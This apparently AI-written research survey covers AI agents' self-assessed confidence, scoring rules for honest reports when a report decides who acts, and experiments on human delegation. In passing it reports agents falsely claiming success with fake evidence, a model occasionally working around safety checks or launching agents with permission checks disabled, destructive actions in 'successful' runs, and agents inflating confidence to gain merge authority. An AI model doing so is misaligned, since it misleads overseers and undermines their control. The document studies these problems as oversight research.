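A system's success rate affects how overconfident it appears, which complicates comparisons between models. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, with two models of 9 billion parameters. Each model read a description of a task, such as configuring a server, and estimated its chance of success before starting. It then made 32 separate attempts, which measure its true chance much better than a single attempt would. The results on one set of 100 tasks were as follows.

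| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Average excess of the estimates over that rate | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Implied average estimate | 86% | 77% | 80% |

Suvarna and colleagues correctly conclude that the small models are worse calibrated. But the average estimates differ by only 9 percentage points, while the success rates differ by 31. The large model is less overconfident here mostly because it succeeds more often, which doesn't require it to be any better at predicting its own success. In one case, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success on the same task. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

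The Brier scores support this reading. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But using GLM-5.2's average success rate as the prediction for every task would have scored 0.20. Knowing an agent's record on similar work was therefore at least as useful as asking the agent about each task.

On a second, harder set of 89 tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 15 points and the small models overestimated theirs by 24 and 41, only two or three points more than on the first set. This is encouraging for a principal who wants to correct for overconfidence, because the average correction from one set of tasks would have worked fairly well on the other.

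The large model had a clearer advantage in judging finished work. For each task, Suvarna and colleagues showed each model 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and had it choose the one most likely to be correct. On the first set of tasks, a random choice would be right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. GLM-5.2 was right 65% of the time and the small models 54% to 55%.

### What a good ranking may measure

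Even a high AUROC can be misleading when a job has many steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, points out that an agent's confidence at a given step can match the outcome because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the attempt is almost over. A principal choosing which tasks to hand over needs an agent that recognises easy tasks, but to decide when to interrupt, she needs one that can tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

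Hathidara tested an older model with 7 billion parameters in simulations of household chores, a text-based game and an online shop. Before any special training, its confidence had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46, about the same as guessing. A formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output, and ignored its confidence, reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. (The model's own scores may be unfairly low. In a related test in the online shop, it gave a readable confidence figure only 8% of the time, and the researcher counted each missing figure as 50%.)

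*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* found a similar effect with the much stronger GPT-5.1. In simulated household chores, multiplying the model's confidence across all the steps, with an adjustment for their number, gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. Replacing every confidence figure with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94, and scoring each attempt only by how short it was gave 0.96 to 0.99. Failed attempts were longer, so any score that reflected length could identify them, and a principal can count the steps without asking the agent.

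### Noticing that a request is incomplete

An agent can also fail because the person left something out of the request. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* removed details from half of the tasks to test whether agents notice this. For example, a shopping request might not give the item's colour, or an instruction to put a mug in a cupboard might not mention the cupboard. The agents could ask for the missing detail.

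GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in 48% of the incomplete household tasks but only about 10% of the incomplete shopping tasks. About three-quarters of the questions it asked while shopping came when nothing was missing. GLM-4.7 did much better, asking for clarification in about 83% of the incomplete shopping tasks, and 69% of its questions were justified. The ability varies a good deal between models and between kinds of task, so a test in one setting is weak evidence of how a model will do in another.

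Rating the request separately from the next action helped most of the five models recognise incomplete requests, but the models remained overconfident. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the experiments. The agents' average success rate was 27.0% with the extra questions about uncertainty, compared with 28.6% without them. The paper suggests that self-assessment uses up reasoning the agent needs for the task, though such a small difference could be due to chance.

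### False reports of success

Many agents never give a percentage and only report that the job is done, which a principal will probably take as near certainty. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined coding agents that work by typing commands and found that, in 26% of failed attempts, the agent claimed success based on fake evidence. The agents began doing this at about the point where the attempt could no longer be saved. A report of success can therefore be least reliable when the principal most needs to know about a failure.

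Newer models still have this problem. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine leading models 69 long software projects in November 2026, each with 5 to 15 stages that built on the agent's own earlier code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed all the stages in 18.5% of its attempts. They report that failing agents often stopped early and announced success after checking the work only against their own expectations. If an agent misunderstands a request, it can write tests based on the same misunderstanding, and its code will then pass them.

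Developers' own reports suggest some progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, states that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim to have completed a task. But it doesn't seem to be more cautious about answering factual questions from memory. It declines to answer them less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

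An agent that can't find its mistakes will also struggle to estimate how likely it is to have made one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested current models on records of failed jobs with 20 to 200 steps, in which people had marked the first mistake. The models couldn't reliably find it.

### Do self-reports draw on internal states?

When an AI system reports that it is 60% sure of succeeding at a task, it may be detecting something about its own processing, which researchers call introspection, or it may be repeating how people usually talk about such tasks. Introspection matters most when an agent faces a new kind of task, because there are no past results to use in correcting its estimates.

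Researchers can test for introspection by checking whether a model predicts itself better than an outsider with the same information can. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records didn't contain. Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than other models' answers did.

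Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used a more direct method called concept injection. The experimenter adds the internal pattern associated with a concept to the model's processing, then asks the model whether it detects anything. She knows which concept she added, so she can check the model's answer.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) explains that Lindsey calls a model's report of its internal state introspective only if it is accurate and meets three other conditions. Changing the state must change the report, the model must not simply infer the state from odd things it has already written, and the report must come from a representation of the state itself. The study changed a model's internal states while keeping the visible text the same, and identified components that influence whether the model reports a change and where. This is good evidence that some reports depend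 on what happens inside the model.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that Lindsey's conclusions go too far because the models detect only that something is unusual, not that someone has altered their internal states. It also re-examines experiments in which models learn to classify their own internal activity. The correct answers were often predictable from the text the model was reading, and when the researchers removed this clue, performance fell almost to chance. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), however, cites Binder's and Lindsey's experiments, among others, as showing that models have real and measurable access to their own states.

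The dispute matters less for delegation than it might seem, because noticing a planted pattern is very different from noticing that one's argument about a database is unsound. Even if Lindsey's side were entirely right, that wouldn't show that models can detect their own mistakes. Song and colleagues offer a more useful standard. They count a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable, or takes less computation, than observing the system from outside, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026).

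The small model in Hathidara's experiments fails this standard, since counting its steps was easier and more accurate than asking for its confidence. Hathidara also measured how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next words, which is a sign of uncertainty. Before training, this measure predicted success better than the model's stated confidence in all three settings, so someone with access to those probabilities could learn more from them than from asking the model how sure it was.

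### Doubt about one's own values

An AI's estimate of its own success is little evidence of whether it wants what its principal wants. For example, an agent that rents 25 servers too many because it likes spare capacity may correctly predict that the booking program will run smoothly all weekend. An agent can also complete a task in an unacceptable way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that some attempts counted as successful included irreversible destructive actions.

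There is much less evidence on whether AI systems can judge their own values. One reason is that researchers can test whether a program works but have no comparable test for what a model values. They can instead ask a model to predict how it would behave and then check the prediction. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* reports that models in Binder's experiments could predict better than chance whether they would give a sycophantic answer, meaning one that flatters the user. This is some evidence that models can recognize an undesirable habit of their own, but sycophancy is common and easy to provoke.

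Rare misbehaviour is harder to predict. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, or starting other agents with their permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. A model that always answered "no" when asked whether it was about to do such a thing would be right more than 99.99% of the time but would never give a warning.

When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the concern it expressed most often was that its self-reports might not be valid. It also often said that it might be giving positive answers only because of its training. The concern is reasonable, but it doesn't help a principal decide which answers to discount. The model may also have learned to express this doubt in training, just as it may have learned to give positive answers.

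## Getting honest self-reports when the report decides who acts

The way developers score an AI system during training affects what it reports about its own reliability. A well-designed scoring rule can make an honest estimate score best, but such a rule is harder to design when a high estimate also lets the system make the decision.

### Why marking answers right or wrong rewards guessing

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. If a model's best answer is only 10% likely to be right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so the model should guess. It also has no reason to state a low confidence, because stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

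The Brier score gives an agent a reason to report its confidence honestly, because misstating it raises the agent's expected loss. An agent that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.24 if it reports 60%, and 0.33 if it reports either 90% or 30%.

The Brier score alone has a loophole if the agent also chooses the answer. An agent can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by combining the two scores. With c as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and r as the stated confidence, the reward is

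c − (r − c)².

An agent that honestly reports a probability p of being right has an expected score of p − p(1 − p) = p². It scores 0.36 on average for an answer it is 60% sure of and 0 for a deliberately wrong one, so it should give its best answer and its true confidence.

Some proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, cannot replace the Brier score here. The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, and the honest agent would get 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

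### When a high estimate wins the decision

Suppose the principal lets the coding agent merge a change whenever it reports at least 86.7% confidence, and otherwise sends the change to a reviewer. She always finds out later whether the change was sound, and uses the Brier score to grade the report. But the agent also gains from merging, perhaps because its training rewarded finished work. Suppose this gain is worth 0.05 on the Brier scale.

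An agent that is 70% sure can get the merge by reporting 86.7%. Doing so raises its expected Brier loss by (0.867 − 0.7)² = 0.028, which is less than the gain of 0.05, so it inflates its report. It does the same whenever its true confidence is between 0.867 − √0.05 = 64.3% and the 86.7% threshold. With the original payoffs, merging a change that is 70% likely to be sound is worth −2 to the principal and review is worth 3, so the exaggeration leaves her 5 worse off.

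Deducting 0.05 from the agent's score whenever it merges cancels the gain, so an honest report is best again. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2012), Boutilier proves that every rule that makes honesty optimal for such an expert is a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. His example is a division head who forecasts demand for a product that her own division would develop.

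The principal has to know the size of the gain. If she deducts only 0.04, the agent still inflates any confidence above 76.7%. If she deducts 0.06, it understates confidences between 86.7% and 96.7% to avoid merging. Boutilier shows that errors like these do limited harm, because they change decisions only near the threshold, where the principal's options are almost equally good. She can limit the harm further by making the score matter more to the agent. If it mattered a hundred times as much, a gain of 0.05 would shift reports by at most 2.2 percentage points.

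A developer who rewards a model for finished work knows how large that reward is, and therefore how much to deduct to offset it. But if the model picked up a preference for acting in some other way, nobody knows how strong that preference is or how much to deduct.

### When only merged changes receive a score

The principal often doesn't learn what would have happened if the agent had acted. For example, if a reviewer rewrites a change before merging it, nobody finds out whether the original would have worked. The agent's report then determines whether the agent is scored at all, which is a problem even if the agent cares only about its score.

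Suppose the agent incurs a Brier loss on each change it merges and nothing on the others. An agent that is 90% sure expects to lose 0.09 if it says so and merges the change. It loses nothing if it reports 80%, which is too low to merge, so it never merges anything. The developer might instead award one point minus the Brier loss for each merged change. An agent that is only 50% sure can then report 86.7%, which is high enough to merge, and expect 0.62 points, so it merges everything. Adding a constant makes no difference to an ordinary forecaster, but here it reverses the agent's behaviour.

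The right constant, 0.867 × 0.133 or about 0.116, makes an agent with exactly 86.7% confidence indifferent between merging and review. An agent that is 90% sure then expects to gain 0.026 by merging, while one that is 80% sure expects to lose 0.049 by exaggerating its confidence in order to merge. The first therefore does best by merging and the second by accepting review. However, the agent that is 80% sure could just as well report 20%, since every figure below the threshold earns it nothing.

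Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that some such gap is unavoidable. If the principal always takes the action the report favours and sees only that action's outcome, no score can make honesty about every option strictly better than lying. A score can still reward honesty about the option she takes. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes the score Othman and Sandholm derived for choosing the option most likely to succeed. An expert that reports a chance r of success for the chosen option earns 2r − r² if the option succeeds and −r² if it fails.

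This is the reward formula that Damani and colleagues use, with actions in place of answers. An expert who honestly recommends an option with an 80% chance of success expects 0.64, compared with 0.36 for an option with a 60% chance.

### Shares in the principal's project

Rewarding accurate forecasts can lead to bad recommendations. Suppose one repair has an 80% chance of fixing a bug and another is certain to fail. An agent judged only by its forecast's Brier score does best by recommending the useless repair, because its expected loss is then 0 instead of 0.16.

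In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which scores avoid this when the principal always follows the recommendation. They prove that such a score can strictly reward honesty about the best action and its expected payoff, but not about any other feature of the action's possible outcomes. Every suitable score amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. With Othman and Sandholm's score, the expert in effect buys shares that pay 1 on success, at a price that starts at zero and rises with each purchase. It stops buying when the price reaches its estimate of the chance of success, which reveals the estimate. The shares also give it a stake in the project's success.

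The principal may want to know more than the expected payoff. Suppose one database migration always gains 3, while another gains 10 nine times in ten and otherwise loses 60. Both are worth 3 on average, so an agent with shares has no reason to tell her which one it recommends. The same limit affects any test of whether an agent's self-doubt has the right structure. The balanced and lopsided experts differed only in how they divided their remaining credence, and a score based on shares doesn't reward reporting that division honestly. The principal would have to collect such details in trials where the answers don't decide anything.

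### Why some designs need occasional random choices

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) considers a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company will pay the expert for any improvement in the forecast for the option it builds.

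If the expert is honest, the company builds wind and pays nothing, because the expert didn't change the forecast for wind. But suppose the expert corrects the solar forecast and also claims that wind is certain to fail. The company then builds solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for the correction. The lie reduces the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 33%.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty about every option is the best strategy in a market of this kind only if the company gives every option some chance of being chosen. The company must also divide the score by that chance. Suppose it builds the option with the worse forecast 5% of the time, and multiplies the payment by 20 when it does. The honest expert now expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, however rarely the company builds solar. The lie about wind carries an expected penalty of 0.32, so it is no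 longer profitable.

They compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those rarely chosen.

Randomizing an AI agent's decisions can be too dangerous. Suppose the principal merges a random 1% of the changes that the agent considers only 20% likely to be sound. With the original payoffs, this lowers her average payoff by 0.2 per such change. If a broken merge could lose 100,000, the reduction would be about 800. Randomly checking changes that the agent is confident about is much safer. Sending 5% of the changes it is 95% sure of to a perfect reviewer lowers her average payoff by only about 0.125 per such change.

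The principal can also avoid random choices by finding out what would have happened, for example by running rejected changes in a copy of the booking system. *Beyond Self-Resolution* treats observing outcomes before the decision as one of several interchangeable remedies, along with random choices, deductions like Boutilier's, and competition between experts.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) develops the last of these. Each expert receives its own score minus its rival's, and the principal judges each action by the more favourable of the two forecasts. Neither expert gains by steering her towards an outcome that is easy to predict, because the rival's forecast becomes easier too. An expert that hides a good option risks losing to a rival that reveals it. But two copies of one model may share a blind spot, and their tied scores would not reveal it.

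Someone also has to decide which outcomes the experts should forecast. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) uses joint scores to find the distinctions that matter to a decision. A forecast that a change is "5% likely to be broken" may be too coarse if "broken" covers both a misspelt label and the loss of every booking. This is again difficult because the principal takes only one action, so she can't tell whether she missed something important about the others.

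### Advice from a biased agent

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser faces no penalty for exaggerating, which is why the agent that wanted 10 servers too many could give the principal only rough advice. An agent that gains the same amount from every merge would give even less informative advice, because without a score it would recommend merging every time.

A score makes exaggeration costly. Suppose the principal learns after the weekend how many servers the program needed. She rents the number the agent reports, and the agent's penalty is k times the square of the error in its report. If it exaggerates by d, it loses (d − 10)² from not getting the servers it wants and kd² from the penalty. The total is smallest when

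d = 10/(1 + k).

With k = 9, the agent exaggerates by one server, so the principal's loss is 1. Her expected loss was 308 with unscored advice and 100 when she let the agent decide. This improvement depends on her seeing the true number and on the agent caring about the penalty.

### Training models to state their confidence

All these results assume an expert who wants a high score. A language model doesn't normally receive a score while it works for a user, but during training the score determines which reports become more likely. The theory therefore predicts which reports training will encourage, but it doesn't establish what the model will pursue afterwards.

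Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They then tested it on the same kind of question and on six other question sets, including mathematics and science.

| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Reward with Brier score |
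|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained task:** accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| **Six other sets:** accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward scored as a model would if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer. Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its share of wrong answers, and its AUROC is no better than chance.

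Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task without much loss of accuracy. Much of this improvement came from the model learning its average success rate. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that gave every answer 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. The model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, as the rise in AUROC shows.

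The gains carried over only partly to other question sets. A calibration error of 0.21 is still large for a principal who relies on a threshold. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence in several incompatible answers also tended to add up to more than 100%. Telling the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty was a poor substitute for the new reward, as it reduced calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC*, a method from October 2026, also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

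### Training on long agent runs

Hathidara applied a similar reward to the same small model in simulated household chores. At each step, the model stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and training scored that confidence against the final outcome. Four versions of the method reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The model still solved about 20% of its tasks.

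Here too, much of the improvement came from learning to expect failure. Unsuccessful attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts. A model that answered 5.7% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained models scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

The first three steps provide better evidence because the length of an attempt can't yet reveal its outcome. At those steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of them with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. So the model's confidence became better at predicting which tasks it would fail. It didn't reliably improve at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which was the measure Hathidara had chosen in advance. A principal could use the model's confidence to decide which chores to hand over,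 but not which attempts to interrupt.

Hathidara then repeated the training in a text-based game, where the model did improve at distinguishing attempts during the first few steps. This shows that the method works in a second setting, but not that a model trained on chores can judge itself in the game, because this model was trained on the game.

An extra reward can easily distort reports. One version added a small bonus for figures near 50% to keep the model from always answering 0% or 100%. With this bonus, an agent that is certain to fail does best by reporting a 14% chance of success. That version had a calibration error of 0.115, compared with 0.054 for a version that instead rewarded figures far from the average for the task.

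### Training models to admit misconduct

A model may also break a rule and conceal it. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write "confessions" after finishing a task. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model lists in each confession the instructions its response should have followed, judges how well the response followed them and notes anything ambiguous. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that writing confessions made up a quarter of the training.

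The important design choice is to reward the confession only for honesty and leave the task reward unchanged. Suppose cheating on a task earns one point and an honest confession earns 0.2. If the model lost that point by confessing, it would do better to stay silent. Because it keeps the point, it earns 1.2 by confessing and 1 by concealing. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep what it gained.

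The separation may be hard to maintain when the confession decides who acts. If a principal withdraws an agent's permissions after each confession, and later training rewards the agent for work that needs those permissions, the agent will again lose reward by confessing. The principal could reduce this problem by keeping confessions made during deployment out of any later training that rewards completed work.

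Confessions also can't reveal problems the model hasn't detected. Winsome Marketing, which summarised the research, reports that most missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or unrecognised mistakes, rather than deliberate deception.

### Telling mistakes from misreports

Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence in its changes, but only 67% of them are sound. It may be 95% sure, or it may be 67% sure and exaggerating to get them merged. The two cases look the same in the record but need different remedies.

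If the agent is mistaken, the principal can rescale its figures, show it its track record or train it on outcomes. Deducting its gain from merging wouldn't change its report, because it already reports what it believes. If the agent is misreporting, a deduction or a separate reward for honesty can help. Rescaling may fail, because an agent that gains from merging can report whatever figure still clears the threshold. Training on outcomes can address both problems, but only if nothing else in the training rewards a high figure, because it discourages figures that don't match results, whatever the cause.

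A principal could try to tell a mistaken agent from a misreporting one by asking for estimates of the same changes twice, once when the figure decides whether the agent may merge and once when it is only logged. The mistaken agent should give 95% both times, while the misreporting one has no reason to exaggerate in the log and might give 67% there. She would need many pairs of estimates, because small differences in wording can also change a model's answers. And if the agent expects the log to affect how much authority it gets later, it has a reason to exaggerate there too.

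## Experiments on how well people decide when to hand over

An honest estimate of an AI's reliability is useful only if the person who receives it responds sensibly. They may have to choose which decisions to delegate, when to follow the AI's advice and what to approve. The case for keeping authority with people depends on how well they make these choices, and researchers have tested all three.

### People and AI systems together

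Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people did 0.53 standard deviations better with the AI than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of people working alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the person and AI together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of them did better alone.

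The first figure matters when a person must stay in charge, for instance because the law requires it, and the second when the principal can give the decision to whoever is better. In one case from the same group's 2024 meta-analysis, described in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, four percentage points lower than the AI alone.

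Results varied widely between experiments. Combinations of a person and an AI did relatively well when each handled different parts of the work, but this is only a correlation. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the analysis, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), help from a small Llama model raised people's performance by 16 percentage points, and help from GPT-4o raised it by 24. The pattern of final answers didn't fit people merely adopting the AI's answers. So people can contribute something of their own, and the difficulty is knowing when to rely on that contribution.

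### Handing over in either direction

An early experiment compared people who could delegate to an AI with an AI that could delegate to people. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), Fügener, Grahl and colleagues had 449 people label 100 photographs, choosing among ten labels for each. An image classifier labelled the same photographs.

| Who decides | Share correct |
|---|---|
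| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who can pass images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that can pass images to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation of every image | 89.9% |

The AI handed an image to a person whenever its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is the threshold for choosing between acting and asking when the reviewer's mistakes are taken into account but their time is not.

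People delegated badly even though they had some idea of their own ability. In a second experiment, they rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. They correctly labeled 87% of the images they kept at the highest rating and 43% at the lowest. But for the harder images, which fewer than 70% of people could label, average certainty hardly depended on how hard the image was. The researchers advised one group to pass on every image they rated below 4. That group delegated 34% of images instead of 13%, but its accuracy was only 76.7%, compared with 74.8% without the advice. When a computer applied the rule, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as the AI's alone.

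The automatic rule also seems to have raised the certainty people reported. In the fitted results, average certainty for an image that 70% of people get right was about 3.3 when the rating decided who answered and 2.9 when it didn't. Fügener and colleagues suggest that some people overstated their certainty so that they could answer themselves. AI systems may also overstate their certainty when their report determines who acts.

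The AI's result of 87% comes with two reservations. First, the people it "delegated" to had labelled all 100 images and the researchers calculated the combined score afterwards, so nobody had to work through a stream of only the hard cases. (*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) reviews an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which delegation by an AI did improve both performance and satisfaction, whether or not people knew about it.) Second, the classifier's confidence matched its accuracy unusually well. Its average confidence was 76.9% and it got 77 images right, whereas current coding agents greatly overestimate their success.

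When the researchers blurred the images, the classifier's accuracy fell to 54%, and people working alone got 48% right. With the best threshold, delegating to people still raised the AI's score to about 63%.

### Confidence that tells a person when to listen

An AI that only gives advice can still help a person decide when to follow it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) studies how much this depends on metacognitive sensitivity, the psychologists' term for discrimination. It shows that a less accurate assistant can be more helpful if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

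Suppose a person is right with probability h and her assistant with probability a. She should follow the assistant when its confidence implies a chance of being right above h, and otherwise rely on herself. If this leads her to reject a share s of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, the chance that her final answer is right is

a(1 − s) + h[a·s + (1 − a)·f].

Suppose a person and her AI assistant are each right 55% of the time, and the assistant's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Li and Steyvers assume that this confidence, measured in log-odds, follows one bell curve when the assistant is right and another of equal width when it is wrong. With the best cut-off, she rejects 5% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she accepts about 522 right answers and 23 wrong ones. She decides the other 455 herself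 and gets 250 of them right. In total, about 77% of the decisions are right, compared with 55% for either of them alone.

An assistant that is right 66% of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5 gives its user no reason to treat one answer differently from another. The best the user can do is follow every answer and be right 66% of the time.

In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, 110 people watched coloured dots move across a screen and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw an assistant's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. On their own, they were right about 55% of the time.

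| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | Accuracy the formula gives | Accuracy people achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

People mostly made good use of the confidence figures, although they did somewhat worse than the formula with three of the five assistants. Each group had only 21 to 23 people. Participants also learned the right answer after every trial, so they could work out what the assistant's confidence meant.

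An AUROC of 0.99 is far above what current agents achieve on long tasks. Kaddour and colleagues tested coding agents before or after the agents did their work, and the highest AUROC was 0.64. At that level, the formula gives a combined accuracy of 67% for an assistant that is right 66% of the time, so its confidence would add only about one percentage point.

Better discrimination can also save reviewers' time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems from the *READY* study whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

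### Misjudging what an AI would choose

Tasks with photographs and dots have right answers, but many decisions depend on what a person wants. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people know what an AI would choose for them in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made choices in nine problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then predicted the average choice OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o made for a busy user in the same problems and one new one. A prediction within 10% of the right figure earned ten cents.

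| Problem | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens risked out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

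In eight of the nine problems, the average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from the average human choice to the AI's choice. In the first problem in the table, people expected the AI to take more risk than they did, but it took much less.

People also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. The same link appeared in a gift problem that participants hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. Participants projected their tastes onto other people to a similar degree, but their average predictions of other people's choices were much more accurate.

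Experience with AI didn't noticeably improve the predictions. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people handed over more decisions when they were more confident that the AI would be right, but their knowledge of AI had no reliable effect. People with mistaken beliefs about an AI are therefore likely to misjudge when to hand over.

GPT-4o is now an old model and had to answer without reasoning first, so the gap may differ for current systems. He and colleagues expect the projection of personal tastes to last longer. People with different tastes make different predictions about the same AI, so some of those predictions must be wrong.

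### Who gains from delegating

He and colleagues also model who should delegate. Their model applies to the earlier choice of how many servers to rent. The right number for a customer is the number her traffic requires plus t, her personal taste for spare capacity. Traffic varies with a standard deviation of 10 servers, and the loss is again the square of the error.

She can rent her usual number without looking at the traffic, for an expected loss of 10² = 100. She can study the traffic at a cost of c and rent exactly the right number. Or she can let an AI choose. The AI knows the traffic but rents what suits the average customer, with an error that averages zero across problems. If b² is the average square of that error, she should delegate when

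b² + t² < min(100, c).

People with unusual preferences gain least because the AI aims to suit the average customer, and t² is larger for people whose tastes are further from the average. When t² exceeds 100 for someone, the AI is no use to that person even if it makes no errors of its own.

This holds only for people who understand the AI. For a customer who misjudges it, the left side becomes r²b² + (1 − ρ)²t², where r is the share of the AI's error she anticipates and ρ is the share of her own taste she projects onto it. Suppose the AI makes no errors for the average customer, studying the traffic takes too much effort, and ρ is 0.4, close to the average in the experiment.

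| Customer's taste, t | Loss she expects from delegating | What she does | Her actual loss | Loss with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | delegates | 25 | 25 |
| 12 | 52 | delegates | 144 | 100 |
| 16 | 92 | delegates | 256 | 100 |
| 17 | 104 | decides herself | 100 | 100 |

The customer with a taste of 17 does better than the one with a taste of 16, because the mismatch is large enough for her to notice. People whose preferences are unusual but not extreme are most at risk.

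Improving the AI can also make a misinformed customer worse off. Suppose a customer with average tastes anticipates only half of the AI's error. If the error is 21 servers, she expects to lose about 110 by delegating, so she keeps the decision and loses 100. If developers reduce the error to 19, she expects to lose about 90 by delegating, so she delegates and loses 361.

### Approving too readily

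A person may still review work after delegating it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a survey of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The paper also describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault.

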